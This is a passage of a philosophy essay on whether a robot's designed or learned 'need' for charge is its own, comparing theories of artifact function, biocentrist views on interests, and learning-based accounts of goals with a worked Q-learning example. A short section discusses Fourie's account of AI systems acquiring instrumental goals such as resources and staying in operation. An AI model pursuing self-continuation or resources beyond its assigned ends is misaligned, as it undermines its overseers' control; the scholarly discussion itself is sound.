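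The third is a *useful slip*. The engineer intends the robot to log a note whenever its charge falls below 60%, but she types the wrong command and the robot goes to its dock instead. The company later notices that this model rarely runs flat and makes thousands more for that reason, although nobody has found the slip.

In the fourth case, users give the drive a new purpose. A care home buys one of the company's ordinary robots and puts its dock beside the medicine cabinet, so that the robot's return each evening reminds the staff to hand out pills.

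The table gives the function that each theory assigns to the drive. "Maker's intention" means the simple version that ignores users.

| Drive | Maker's intention | Millikan | Eaton | Artiga | Capraru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | charging | charging (derived) | none | charging (marginal) | charging |
| Thousandth unit | charging | charging (direct and derived) | charging | charging (paradigm) | charging |
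| Useful slip, first robot | logging | logging (derived) | none | logging (marginal) | logging |
| Useful slip, later robots | logging | charging (direct), logging (derived) | charging | charging and logging (both marginal) | charging and logging |
| New purpose, one care home | charging | charging, and on one reading reminding | charging | charging (paradigm), reminding (marginal) | charging |

Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes set out four requirements for a theory of artifact function. They argue that etiological theories based on copying can't meet one of them, because the first item of a new kind has no history of copying. A prototype is an especially hard case because it has no present success either.

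Millikan says that a thing can be a can opener even if it resembles no earlier can opener and doesn't open cans, provided someone designed it to open them. Under Roloff's third condition, a product needs to come about in only roughly the normal way, so the failure doesn't cancel the function. A false belief can still be a belief for the same reason.

Eaton could reply that inventions are less new than they look. Edison's phonograph came after two French machines, one of which could record sound but not play it back. The prototype may well contain a gauge and a motor controller of familiar types, which would have functions because they are copies of earlier devices. But the new loop as a whole would still have no function, so it could not malfunction.

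Griffiths tries to solve this problem with the example of an old racing car's tapered tail. Its designer meant the tail to reduce drag, but neither it nor the tail of any earlier car did so. Griffiths says that the designer chose it over imagined alternatives in an imagined environment made up of the designer's beliefs, where it did reduce drag. The prototype would likewise be for charging because it worked in the engineer's imagination. This gives the right result, but it relies on her beliefs to give the prototype its function, which copying was supposed to do. It also fails if she never considered an alternative, and Capraru points out that designers often don't.

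Preston accepts that her theory has some drawbacks. As Artiga describes it, a thing can have one kind of function from its history of copying and another from what it now contributes to a larger system. A new drive that worked could have the second kind, but the prototype has neither. Preston sees the appeal of saying that such things have functions, but she gives up that claim because she thinks no theory can accommodate everything. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), her reply to Vermaas and Houkes, she argues that theories based on intention, including theirs, fail another of the four requirements.

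Vermaas and Houkes's own approach relies on intentions, but it also requires some support for the idea that a thing could do its job. This requirement keeps a tea bag from having the function of taking someone to the moon. It would presumably allow a prototype with one faulty wire, though perhaps not one with a hopeless design.

Artiga rejects the rule. He mentions Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy that amounts to one part duck offal in $10^{400}$ parts water. Scientists who object that it doesn't treat illness are assuming that treating illness is its purpose. He seems right. An engineer with a hopeless design has still built a charging drive, though one that doesn't work, and it would be odd if making the design worse could stop the drive from being a failure.

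Everyone agrees that the drive in the thousandth unit is for charging, and that a unit with a loose wire is faulty. They disagree about what the success of the first 999 units adds. A simple intentionalist thinks it adds nothing, whereas on Eaton's theory the function comes entirely from that success. On Millikan's theory, the drive gets the same function twice, from the engineer's intention and from copying. Artiga objects that this multiplies functions needlessly. For Capraru, the drive serves its makers by serving its users, just as a car helps the company sell more cars by carrying its owner around.

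The first robot's trip to the dock is a useful accident. Eaton discusses a similar case from Larry Wright, in which a small nut comes loose in an engine and lands where it happens to adjust a badly set valve. Adjusting valves is not the nut's function, even if it does it well. If intentions determine function, the engineer's line of code is for making a note in the log, and it fails to do that.

The company makes the later robots because of what the slip does, so in them charging is no longer an accident. If it had kept making the model only because it was cheap, the slip would have been copied with the rest of the program and charging would still be an accident. Simple intentionalism gives the wrong answer here, since on that view the line is still only for logging. Millikan's theory describes the case accurately: the line performs a function nobody intended and fails to perform its intended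 function, logging. This also answers Artiga's complaint about needless functions, because direct and derived functions can differ, which makes it useful to have both even where they agree.

If the engineer later finds the slip and decides to leave it in, charging becomes a paradigm function on Artiga's theory, because deliberately leaving something unchanged can count as control. An intentionalist could then agree that the line is for charging, but only from that day on, even though the company had already made thousands of robots because of it.

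The care home's new purpose for the drive is a less clear case. Eaton would treat the reminder as a use, not a function, like using a fork to scrape pans. Artiga would say the drive gains a marginal function at once, because the staff control the robot and intend to use it this way.

Readers of Millikan disagree about whether, on her account, intended use can give a thing a function. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* says that a screwdriver inherits a derived function from its user's intention to drive this screw into this piece of wood. On that reading, the charging drive would have the derived function of reminding the staff this evening. Artiga, however, says he differs from Millikan in holding that intended use can give a thing a function. Millikan's rough definition fits Artiga's reading better, since it gives derived functions to things that a device has produced, and the staff did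 not produce the drive. They did produce the arrangement of dock and cabinet, so that arrangement can have the function of reminding them.

Capraru's theory gives a similar result, because the care home is not one of the robot's originators. The home would be one if it had commissioned the robot, just as a customer who orders a suit is indirectly one of its originators.

On Eaton's account, reminding would become a function of the drive if other care homes copied the idea and the company kept making the robot because they bought it for the reminders. This could happen without any change to the robot's gauge, its target of 60% or its trips to the dock. Eaton describes a similar change in the cigarette-lighter socket in cars, which now serves mainly as a power outlet for portable devices.

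## Is a designed need only borrowed?

A charging drive can get a new function because a care home and a manufacturer change what they want, without anyone touching the robot. This makes it tempting to say that the need for charge was never really the robot's. The argument goes as follows:

1. The standard for the robot's charging drive depends on its designer's purposes.
2. A standard that depends on someone else's purposes is not the system's own.
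3. Therefore, the robot's need for charge is not its own.

The argument seems to leave the bee alone, because nobody wanted her to be hungry.

The premise about designers is hard to dispute, although "designer" may be too narrow. Theories of designed function differ on whose purposes matter, but they all depend on somebody's. Even on Eaton's theory, which leaves out the engineer's intentions, the drive's function is charging because people kept making robots that stayed charged. A robot with a flat battery stops whatever its maker wants, but stopping is a failure only if the robot was supposed to keep going. If a film studio had built the same robot to run down on camera, stopping would be a success.

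The premise about ownership is true by definition if "own" means own in source. If it means own in benefit, the premise needs support, because a target that someone else sets can still be good for the person who meets it, as when a physiotherapist tells a patient to walk for half an hour a day. So the argument shows at most that the robot's need is not its own in source.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

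The argument descends from Aristotle's contrast between natural things and products of craft. According to Moss and Nicholson (2011), Aristotle founded the systematic study of organisms on the idea that they have purposes by nature. In the *Physics*, he holds that a natural thing has within itself a source of its characteristic changes, whereas a product of craft, as such, does not. An oak grows, feeds itself and produces more oaks. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to put it back together. The oak's purposes are intrinsic to it, while the bed's purpose, to be slept on, is extrinsic because it comes from the people who make and use beds.

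Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in 1790. In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel makes another, and the watch can't replace a missing part. The parts of a tree produce and maintain each other. Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes of this kind, though we can't know that they do. Nicholson (2013) uses the contrast to argue against describing organisms as machines. In Nicholson's view, the most important difference is that organisms are intrinsically purposive and machines only extrinsically so.

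Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's contrast to advanced AI systems, which Fourie regards as complex artifacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. The paper is mainly about instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which help a system achieve some other goal. Fourie explains them with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case if a certain end is to come about. For example, building a house requires bricks and beams. Similarly, a system that has to pursue an end for a long time may have to acquire resources, even if no designer thought of giving it that goal.

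Hypothetical necessity helps the borrowing argument cover a case it might otherwise miss. Suppose an engineer asks only for clean floors, and the robot's learning program arrives at a policy of charging before the battery runs low. Nobody chose the charging target, but the robot needs charge only because somebody wants clean floors, so its need still depends indirectly on a person's purposes. Hypothetical necessity alone doesn't separate robots from bees, though. Aristotle also applied it to living things, and a bee must have sugar if it is to live, so the difference must lie in where the end comes from.

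Fourie holds that the ends of AI systems come from outside because these systems are artifacts. That is plausible for a robot that cleans floors, but neither Aristotle's test nor Kant's is really about who made a thing. If a chemist made an acorn and it grew into an oak, the oak would pass both tests, because it would have a source of growth within itself and its parts would maintain each other. The old contrast is therefore closer to ownership in upkeep than to ownership in source, and it supports the borrowing argument less than its modern users suggest.

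### Dennett's parity reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to a similar argument about meaning. John Searle and others had argued that computers can't think because their intentionality, the property of being about something as a map is about a town, is derived from their programmers, whereas ours is intrinsic. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, explains that most critics tried to show that a computer's intentionality isn't derived, while Dennett argued that ours is derived too. In his view, a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about groceries than a shopping list on paper. He argued that natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes, much as programmers designed computers.

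Many philosophers dismissed or ignored the suggestion as too radical. This surprised Dennett (1994), who points out in *Postscript, 1994* that the biology behind it was not controversial.

The same reply applies to needs. If every need installed by an outside process is borrowed, then the bee's need is borrowed too, because natural selection installed it. Either the bee's need and the designed need are both borrowed, or neither is.

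Nanay thinks Dennett can accept the obvious objection that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, as long as selection explains our minds in the same way as a programmer explains a program. Nanay agrees that a programmer has a plan before the program exists and that selection has none, and adds that most biologists would be scandalized to hear of "the intentionality of natural selection".

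That is too generous to Dennett if the dispute is about needs. The borrowing argument's first premise is about purposes. It doesn't imply that a need is borrowed just because something outside the system produced it, and nobody should accept that claim, since everything about an animal has outside causes. Nanay makes a related point with a shirt that is white today partly because its owner didn't spill coffee on it this morning, though its colour is not borrowed from the owner's carefulness.

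Dennett could insist that selection does have purposes. He describes its intentionality as "just as real" as ours, only harder to discern because selection works slowly and on a vast scale. He also writes of genes as having interests that they can't act on quickly enough by themselves. But it is hard to see how a gene could have interests if a bee doesn't. If mindless things can't have interests, the bee can't be borrowing them from its genes, and if they can, there is no reason to grant interests to the genes but not to the bee.

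One of Nanay's two other objections to Dennett comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Like Buller, Sober doubts that selection explains why a particular animal has its traits, because he thinks selection only eliminates. Nanay accepts that Dennett might avoid this objection by talking about whole populations, since selection could still explain why a trait is common.

The other objection is about what it takes to give something a function. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, the design is enough to explain what that corkscrew is for. Natural selection, however, acted on the hearts of an animal's ancestors, so it can explain the function of the animal's own heart only if all these hearts are of the same type. Nanay considers three ways to say what makes them so:

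- They might have the same function, but then the explanation is circular, because function is what it was supposed to explain.
- They might have the same structure, but a fish's heart has one auricle, most reptiles' hearts have two, and a malformed heart may look like none of these.
- They might come from copies of the same genes, but so do an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, which are clearly different types of trait.

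Nanay argues that counting only recent copies reintroduces function, because what counts as recent depends on when selection began to favour a different effect. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, but stresses that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

The reasoning is less circular than Nanay suggests. Biologists can investigate what selection favoured in the forelimbs of early birds before they decide what an eagle's wing is for. The objection also undermines any defence of the bee's need, because the selected-effects theory takes the same step from the hunger of past bees to the hunger of this one. If that step is illegitimate, the bee's hunger has no standard at all, so the objection cannot show that the standard is her own.

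The parity reply fails because an engineer has purposes and natural selection doesn't. This supports the borrowing argument only modestly. It shows that the bee's need isn't borrowed from anybody, but neither is a pebble's weight, and that doesn't give the pebble a need of its own.

### Created, bred and synthetic animals

The difference between source and benefit is easier to see in living things that somebody designed. Suppose that a deity made the first honeybee to pollinate an orchard, and gave her hunger so that she would visit the flowers. According to the borrowing argument, the standard for her hunger belongs to the deity. This is right as a claim about source. But sugar would nourish her exactly as it nourishes an evolved bee, and she would starve without it. If sugar is good for an evolved bee, it is very hard to deny that it is good for her. Many people have believed that a god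 made animals for human use, and they have not usually inferred that an ox has no need of its own for grass.

The created bee is a difficulty for Dennett too. If we discovered that a deity had designed us, we would learn something new and important about whose purposes our drives serve. But on Dennett's view we were artifacts all along, so the discovery would only correct our mistake about who designed us.

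The deity might then leave the bees alone for a million years. Selection would preserve hunger in their descendants, and on theories that base function on recent history, their hunger would have a selected function. Its standard would gradually stop depending on the deity's purposes, though the hunger might work exactly as before. Ownership in source can change in this way, but it would be very odd if sugar slowly became good for bees as more time passed since the deity's plan.

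Selective breeding gives a mixed result. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses the Merino sheep, which people bred to have long wool for textiles. The function of its wool depends on what breeders wanted, but the functions of its heart and legs do not, and the sheep still has ends, such as survival and reproduction, that are independent of ours. So one has to ask of each need separately whether it is borrowed, and most of a sheep's needs existed before people began breeding sheep.

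Breeders can also alter a drive. If farmers bred sheep to stay hungry long after they had eaten enough, because fat sheep sell for more, the extra hunger would serve the farmers' purpose of fattening the sheep. It would also push the sheep to eat grass that they don't need and that may make them ill. Honeybees are not a purely evolved case either, since beekeepers have bred them for gentleness and for how much honey they store.

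Synthetic organisms come closer to the robot. In 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that ran on a genome they had assembled chemically. But the genome was almost entirely a copy of a natural one, and they put it into an existing cell whose other parts had evolved. In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, Kingma considers a cleaner case, an organism designed and built entirely by people. If it were a bacterium, it would take in nutrients, repair its membrane and die if the nutrients ran out. Its needs would be its own in the sense that it would have to meet them to maintain itself, but they would have come from its designers.

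If engineers built a living honeybee from bottled chemicals, the borrowing argument would imply that her needs were borrowed, like the robot's, even if nobody could tell her apart from the bees in the next hive. Someone could accept that as a claim about where her needs came from, but it would be much harder to accept that she has nothing to gain from a meal while the bee beside her does.

### Whether artifacts can have interests

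Environmental ethicists have argued for decades about what kinds of things can benefit, mostly with trees in mind. Biocentrists hold that every living thing, including organisms that feel nothing, has interests that we should take into account. In this sense, anything that can be benefited or harmed has interests, even if it has no mind. Weed killer is useful to a gardener because it is bad for weeds, so talk of what is good or bad for a plant can't be only about what people want from it, though critics of biocentrism often say it is.

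Biocentrists usually defend their view by pointing out that organisms have parts and processes with functions, which work towards ends such as survival. A tree's roots are for absorbing water, so watering the tree is good for it. Moosavi points out that a chef's knife also has parts with functions. Its blade is curved to rock on a board, and its edge is sharp to cut finely. If having such parts is enough for having interests, a knife has interests too. The biocentrist Paul Taylor replied that a machine's goals are "derivative" while those of a living thing are "original". This is the borrowing argument again, but Taylor uses it to draw a conclusion about benefit.

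The philosopher Gary Varner tried to exclude artifacts from having interests by basing interests on natural selection. He held that something is in the interest of an organism without feelings if it contributes to a biological function, and that only natural selection gives a part such a function. In 2012, Sune Holm challenged this view with Arto, an imaginary organism that scientists make from scratch only to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto's membrane controls what enters and leaves, and if it tears, Arto will die, just as a yeast cell would. But Arto has no ancestors that selection could have acted on, so on Varner's account the tear doesn't harm it. Holm took this as a reason to base interests on an organism's ability to maintain itself.

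Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, agrees that Varner's account fails but thinks a small change would fix it. Natural selection and design are both selection processes. Arto's membrane is for filtering because its designers chose it for that. Arto's interests therefore still depend on its history, which includes its designers' choices.

The repair implies that if design can give Arto interests, it can also give them to a robot. Basl accepts this and therefore rejects what he calls the "central dogma" of environmental ethics, according to which organisms have goods of their own that deserve moral consideration and artifacts do not. Instead of making this repair, *Organism and Artifact?* argues that theories based on causal history can't properly explain the functions of "Paley organisms", living systems that an intelligent designer has made.

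Two years later, Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) answered the objection that a machine's interests are only derivative. If the objection means that machines exist only because we have a use for them, the same is true of a field of corn, yet a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. If it means that we can't explain a machine's ends without mentioning somebody's intentions, that is also true of dogs, whose present form owes much to what early humans wanted. It can even be true of people, since a child whose parent influenced their choice of career still benefits from a later promotion.

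These examples show that achieving an end can be good for the thing that has it, even when someone else's purposes explain why it has that end. They don't show that achieving such an end is good for a machine. The child grows up to care about the career, and that is at least part of why the promotion is good for her, regardless of who caused her to care. A charging robot might have nothing that corresponds to her caring. If so, the comparison shows only that being designed doesn't prevent charging from being good for the robot.

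Basl concludes that if organisms without feelings have interests because of their functions, so do machines. He calls these "teleo interests" and distinguishes them from psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking or minding something. The conclusion is conditional, so it can also be used to argue against biocentrism. Moosavi notes that several philosophers find it absurd that a knife could have interests, and take this as a reason to deny that functions give interests to trees.

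Basl grants that machines have interests but argues that we can disregard those interests. He was writing in 2014 about chess computers, missile guidance systems, IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, and he saw no evidence that any of them had attitudes. Even if they did, nobody knew what they liked or disliked, and people are not to blame for neglecting obligations they couldn't have known about.

Teleo interests are easier to identify, since a machine's functions are usually obvious. But we mostly use machines for what they are meant to do, so conflicts are rare. When conflicts do occur, Basl thinks that our legitimate psychological interests win, and he writes that "you may recycle your computers with impunity." People may likewise have themselves sterilized, although this frustrates the function of their reproductive organs. He also thinks it would be permissible for biologists to grow a million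 trees and then destroy them, if this taught them something important about the origins of plant life and had no other bad effects.

Moosavi is not convinced. People use machines in ways their designers never intended, and it is unclear why even our weakest whim should outweigh a machine's interest, if it has one. In later work, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies. Most of us would say she has no duty to spare them. As Moosavi points out, this could be because their interests don't matter or because they have none. The example of the million trees raises the same doubt, since if any legitimate wish outweighs a million such interests, it is reasonable to wonder whether they are interests at all.

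### Who benefits from a function?

Moosavi thinks Basl makes an earlier mistake, which is trying to derive a benefit from a causal history. The philosopher Mark Bedau describes a stick that floats down a river, brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but the stick doesn't stay in order to create a backwash and gains nothing by creating one. Bedau also argues that some clay crystals meet the conditions for natural selection because they copy themselves, some faster than others, but we don't think a crystal is better off for multiplying.

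Moosavi also points out that even when something clearly has an end, it may not be what benefits. An exercise routine can have the purpose of making someone fitter, but only the person benefits. Basl assumes that whatever has an end benefits from achieving it. By that reasoning, a heart would benefit from pumping blood, separately from any benefit to the animal.

Moosavi's own proposal starts from a different theory of function, which Bedau and Peter McLaughlin defend. On this theory, something has a function only if performing it is good for someone or something. When a car carries people around, the people benefit, and carrying them would not be a function of the car if it had no connection with anyone's ends. But absorbing water is a function of a tree's roots even if no outsider benefits, so the beneficiary must be the tree.

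Moosavi's version improves the borrowing argument. In it, the robot's need is derivative because charging counts as a need only through what it does for somebody else. Who caused the need is irrelevant. A Merino sheep's survival is the sheep's own end, however much breeders interfered with its ancestors, and a synthetic bacterium can have its own ends too. The argument therefore separates the robot from the designed organisms, which Taylor's version could not do.

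As Moosavi acknowledges, many philosophers reject the theory of function this argument depends on. Neander, for example, defines a trait's function by its contribution to ancestors' fitness, without reference to anything good. The argument also fits a tree better than a worker bee. Moosavi cites Nicholson's observation that we attribute functions to whole artifacts and to the parts of organisms, but not to whole organisms, because an organism doesn't work for the benefit of anything outside it. But a worker bee arguably does, since we naturally ask what guards or foragers are for and answer by referring to the colony. If an outside beneficiary makes a need derivative, the worker's hunger may be derivative too.

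A function that benefits someone else can also benefit the system itself. A sheep's wool clothes people and keeps the sheep warm. Charging a cleaning robot gives its owner clean floors, but that doesn't settle whether charging also benefits the robot. This is compatible with Moosavi's conclusion, which is only that a robot's functions give us no reason to think it has interests. Moosavi also says that the argument brings out our existing commitments but can't independently establish which things have interests. Someone who already believes that charging benefits the robot could therefore accept Moosavi's theory of function and count the robot as a beneficiary.

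### A robot built to destroy itself

The charging robot's function happens to keep it running, so it is easy to confuse fulfilling that function with faring well. Suppose that an engineer builds another robot to test a scrapyard press. It uses a sensor to measure its distance from the press and drives forward until that distance reaches its target of zero. If its battery runs low on the way, it stops to charge, then continues. The press then flattens it. Guided missiles work in much the same way.

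The robot has done everything it was supposed to do. If whatever promotes a thing's ends is good for it, being crushed was good for this robot, and a passer-by who dragged it to safety would have harmed it. Basl could accept that. He mentions a view on which such goods are only relative to an end, so the press is good for the robot only in the sense that it brings about the end its designer gave it. This use of "good for" is clear, but we learn nothing from it about how well the robot's existence is going.

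If being crushed is bad for the robot because it destroys it, then the standard for what is good for the robot comes from the idea that a thing has a stake in its own continued existence, not from the robot's design, which called for its destruction. That idea needs a defence that doesn't mention the engineer. Perhaps neither the press nor the passer-by can do the robot any good or harm. In that case the charging robot gains nothing from its dock either, even though its drive works and its battery is full.

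A trait can harm its bearer by doing what it was selected for even when nobody designed it, so the harm does not come from borrowing. A worker bee's sting, for example, can kill her while doing exactly what selection favoured it for. Holm gives an example in which people did choose the function. Scientists have given laboratory mice a gene that causes cancer, and they keep it in the mice because of the tumours. On a theory that counts design as selection, the gene is therefore for causing cancer, even though cancer is bad for the mice.

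Basl could say that a tumour serves one of the mouse's ends but frustrates many others, so it is bad for the mouse overall. That verdict is right overall, but it still implies that the tumour does the mouse a little good, which is hard to believe. The robot has far fewer ends. If the engineer changes its target from the press to the dock, which might take one line of code, the press goes from the best thing that could happen to it to the worst. No comparable change in what the scientists want could make cancer good for a mouse.

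## Needs acquired by learning or training

An engineer can train a robot to return to its dock instead of programming it to do so. She can let the robot move about at random and give it a reward signal whenever it connects to the dock. After enough trials, it will go there when its charge is low. A forager bee's habit of visiting a particular patch of clover is also learned, since she had to find out that the clover was there. Some philosophers think that learning can set a standard of success, just as natural selection and design can. If they are right, a robot might acquire a need that doesn't derive from its engineer.

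### Dretske's learning condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour under the control of thought, and that only learning can put thought in control. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions:

1. The system has a type of internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
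3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and forms a link between that visual state and pecking. The link formed because the state occurred when red pellets were in view. For Dretske, the state has therefore come to represent red pellets, and what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

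Dretske counts neither a thermostat nor the scarlet gilia as an agent, because neither learned the link between its internal state and its behaviour. An engineer designed the thermostat so that a state that correlates with low temperature turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must have some state that correlates with the season, but evolution linked that state to the colour change.

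Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the link has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to reply only that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. A better reply is that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. If red pellets turn bitter, the bird can learn to avoid them, whereas the thermostat will keep turning on the heating whatever the result.

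A charging loop wired in by an engineer fails Dretske's learning condition, as a thermostat does. Any part of a bee's hunger that owes nothing to learning also fails, so the condition doesn't separate animals from machines. Yet in 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. But people can build a system that then learns for itself, and Butlin finds Dretske's claim surprising because Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

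### Whether learning creates new functions

Dretske's conditions concern what causes a behaviour, not whether it has a function. The usual selected-effects theory has trouble explaining how a bee's learned visits to this particular patch of clover could have a function, because natural selection never favoured them. Garson's generalized selected-effects theory solves this by not requiring reproduction. A thing can acquire a function if it outlasts others in a population because of some effect it has. For example, if a connection between a bee's nerve cells outlasts others because it gets her to the clover, then getting her there is its function, even though the connection isn't a copy of an earlier one.

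Roloff replies that Millikan's theory already covers these cases. Selection gave animals a mechanism for strengthening whatever behaviour has led to reward in their own surroundings. When a bee's surroundings contain clover, the resulting habit has the derived function of getting the bee to clover. Garson concedes that derived functions can explain such cases, but thinks that a good theory of function shouldn't need them to do so.

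The two approaches differ on addiction. Normally a rewarding outcome releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the behaviour that led to that outcome. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines raise dopamine whether or not anything rewarding has happened. Garson and David Papineau argue that the resulting habit has the function of getting the drug, and that Millikan's theory can't give it a derived function because the mechanism isn't working normally. Roloff answers that a product needs only a roughly normal origin to have a derived function, and that the strengthening process works properly but in unusual circumstances, like a working coffee machine with no coffee in it.

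That answer gives the habit a derived function, but presumably the function is to bring the kind of benefit that reward usually signals. If so, a smoker's habit fails to perform its function every time she lights a cigarette, whereas on Garson's theory it succeeds.

Garson's and Roloff's theories also differ in how much learning they cover. *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not. A bee that follows a waggle dance can learn where the nectar is without trying several places and keeping the best. It would be hard to identify a new function there using Garson's theory, because nothing has outlasted any competitors. Roloff's approach avoids this difficulty because something can have a derived function without going through rounds of selection. Even where there is competition, Roloff thinks the hardest part for Garson's theory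 is showing that the competitors form a definite population.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that natural selection and learning from feedback are two different ways in which a feature can become stable because of its effects, and that in both cases it then has the function of producing them. But persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give something a function. Butlin mentions a leaking gas hose whose fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak lasts because of its effects, but its function isn't to poison people. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about an outcome reliably in varied conditions.

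### Why an image classifier has no goals

Butlin accepts that learning gives rise to functions but thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training program slightly adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error relative to the correct label. After many images, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and leads it to give "panda" a high probability. Training preserved the pattern's effect on the output because of this correlation, so AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions.

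Even so, it would be strange to say that AlexNet is trying to achieve anything. Its panda pattern has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the game score, and its outputs were moves such as pressing a joystick button. Nobody gave it the correct moves, so it had to learn from changes in the score, and a move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach the highest scores later. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one image did not affect which image came next.

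For Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning uses information about how the system's outputs change its later inputs, and functions to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. We can then explain a move by what it tends to contribute later. This explanation attributes a goal to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with its environment through a series of moves. DQN therefore has goals as well as parts with functions.

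Butlin argues that a system must both learn and be sensitive to the consequences of its actions to have goals. A robot with a fixed program for getting through one maze takes each step for the sake of later ones, but it has no goals because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best has no goals either if its choices never change the situation it faces. Butlin also excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, since their outputs during training don't affect what they see next. Training them with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could change that.

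Someone could also train a second network to copy DQN, using screens from the game labelled with the moves DQN made. The copy might play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin denies that it has goals, because its training only compared its moves with DQN's. DQN, by contrast, keeps its goals even if engineers switch off its learning. Butlin thinks agency depends on history, and so accepts that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

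If engineers switch off learning in both networks, their later behaviour will not show which one has the goal. Anyone who wants goals to predict behaviour will find that hard to accept. But selected-effects theorists already accept something similar about functions, since two hearts can pump equally well and still differ in function.

### How a robot learns to seek its dock

DQN learned by a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward it can expect in total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it corrects the estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error:

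$$R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot with a low battery receives a reward of 10 when it connects to its dock, which ends the episode. The robot drives from the kitchen to the hall, where the dock is, and receives no reward for the drive, so $R=0$. It values the best action in the hall, connecting to the dock, at 10. Before this trip, it valued the drive at 4. If $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $0+0.9\times10-4=5$.

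The error is positive because going to the hall turned out better than the robot's estimate. If the program corrects the estimate by a fifth of the error each time, this trip raises it from 4 to 5. Repeated trips bring it close to 9, where the error is zero.

This can change what the robot does. Suppose it could also stay in the kitchen and sweep under the table, which would earn 6 immediately but drain the battery. While its estimate for going to the hall is 4, sweeping ranks higher. As long as it sometimes goes to the hall anyway, the estimate will rise above 6 and the robot will start leaving the kitchen in time to charge.

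The value then passes back to earlier actions. Suppose the robot's estimate for driving from the bedroom to the kitchen is 2. Once the best action in the kitchen is worth 9, that trip produces an error of $0+0.9\times9-2=6.1$, so its estimate rises too. The trip doesn't charge the battery or earn any reward, but the robot now makes it because it leads to the dock.

The robot meets Dretske's conditions, since its gauge and camera put it into states that correlate with low charge and with its location, and it has learned what to do in those states. It also meets Butlin's. Strictly, though, its goal is the reward it gets for connecting to the dock. If the dock's power supply failed and the reward kept coming, the robot would keep seeking the dock and run out of charge there. Its learned drive would still produce what training had favoured, but its need for charge would go unmet.

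Training also has by-products. If the robot's route to the dock always goes around a rug, an observer might wrongly conclude that it has learned to avoid rugs. Elber-Dorozko warns against similar mistakes about brains in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and explain the match by saying that evolution or learning shaped the brain for the same task. In one well-known case, a network trained to recognize objects predicted nearly half of the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain.

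Elber-Dorozko accepts that such networks are useful for prediction, but points out that many of a brain's abilities are side effects of processes that shaped it for something else. People can play chess, for example, though evolution didn't shape their brains for it. Someone who had never seen a lightbulb might notice that it gets hot when connected to electricity, as a radiator does, and model it as a radiator. That model would leave out the fact that the bulb is designed to give light.

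On any of the theories of learned function, going around the rug is a function of the robot's program only if doing so helped earn the reward. We could check this by retraining the robot with the rug in the only doorway. If it learns to drive over the rug, it probably hadn't learned to avoid rugs as such.

### Who chose the reward

The engineer decided that docking would earn the robot a reward of 10. If she had rewarded it for sitting in a cupboard, the same formula would have taught it to seek the cupboard. This suggests that learning only passes the engineer's norm on to the robot, and that the premise about the designer's purposes is as true of a trained robot as of one with a fixed program.

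On Roloff's reading of Millikan, the robot's habit gets its function from the learning program, which gets its own from the engineer's intentions. Under Garson's theory, the habit's function could be direct because it would come from a selection process inside the robot. But the reward would still determine which connections persisted, so a direct function can also depend on someone's purposes.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers a possible reply, which is that an agent has to own the mechanism that leads to its actions and comes to own it by learning. Räz illustrates this with a program whose memory is a network of nodes, with a probability for each step between them. In one game, an attacker shows a left or right arrow before it moves, and the program has to move the same way to block it. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. Successful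 blocks earn rewards, which change the probabilities, and the program gradually gets better. Räz describes this process as the designers handing over control and the program acquiring it.

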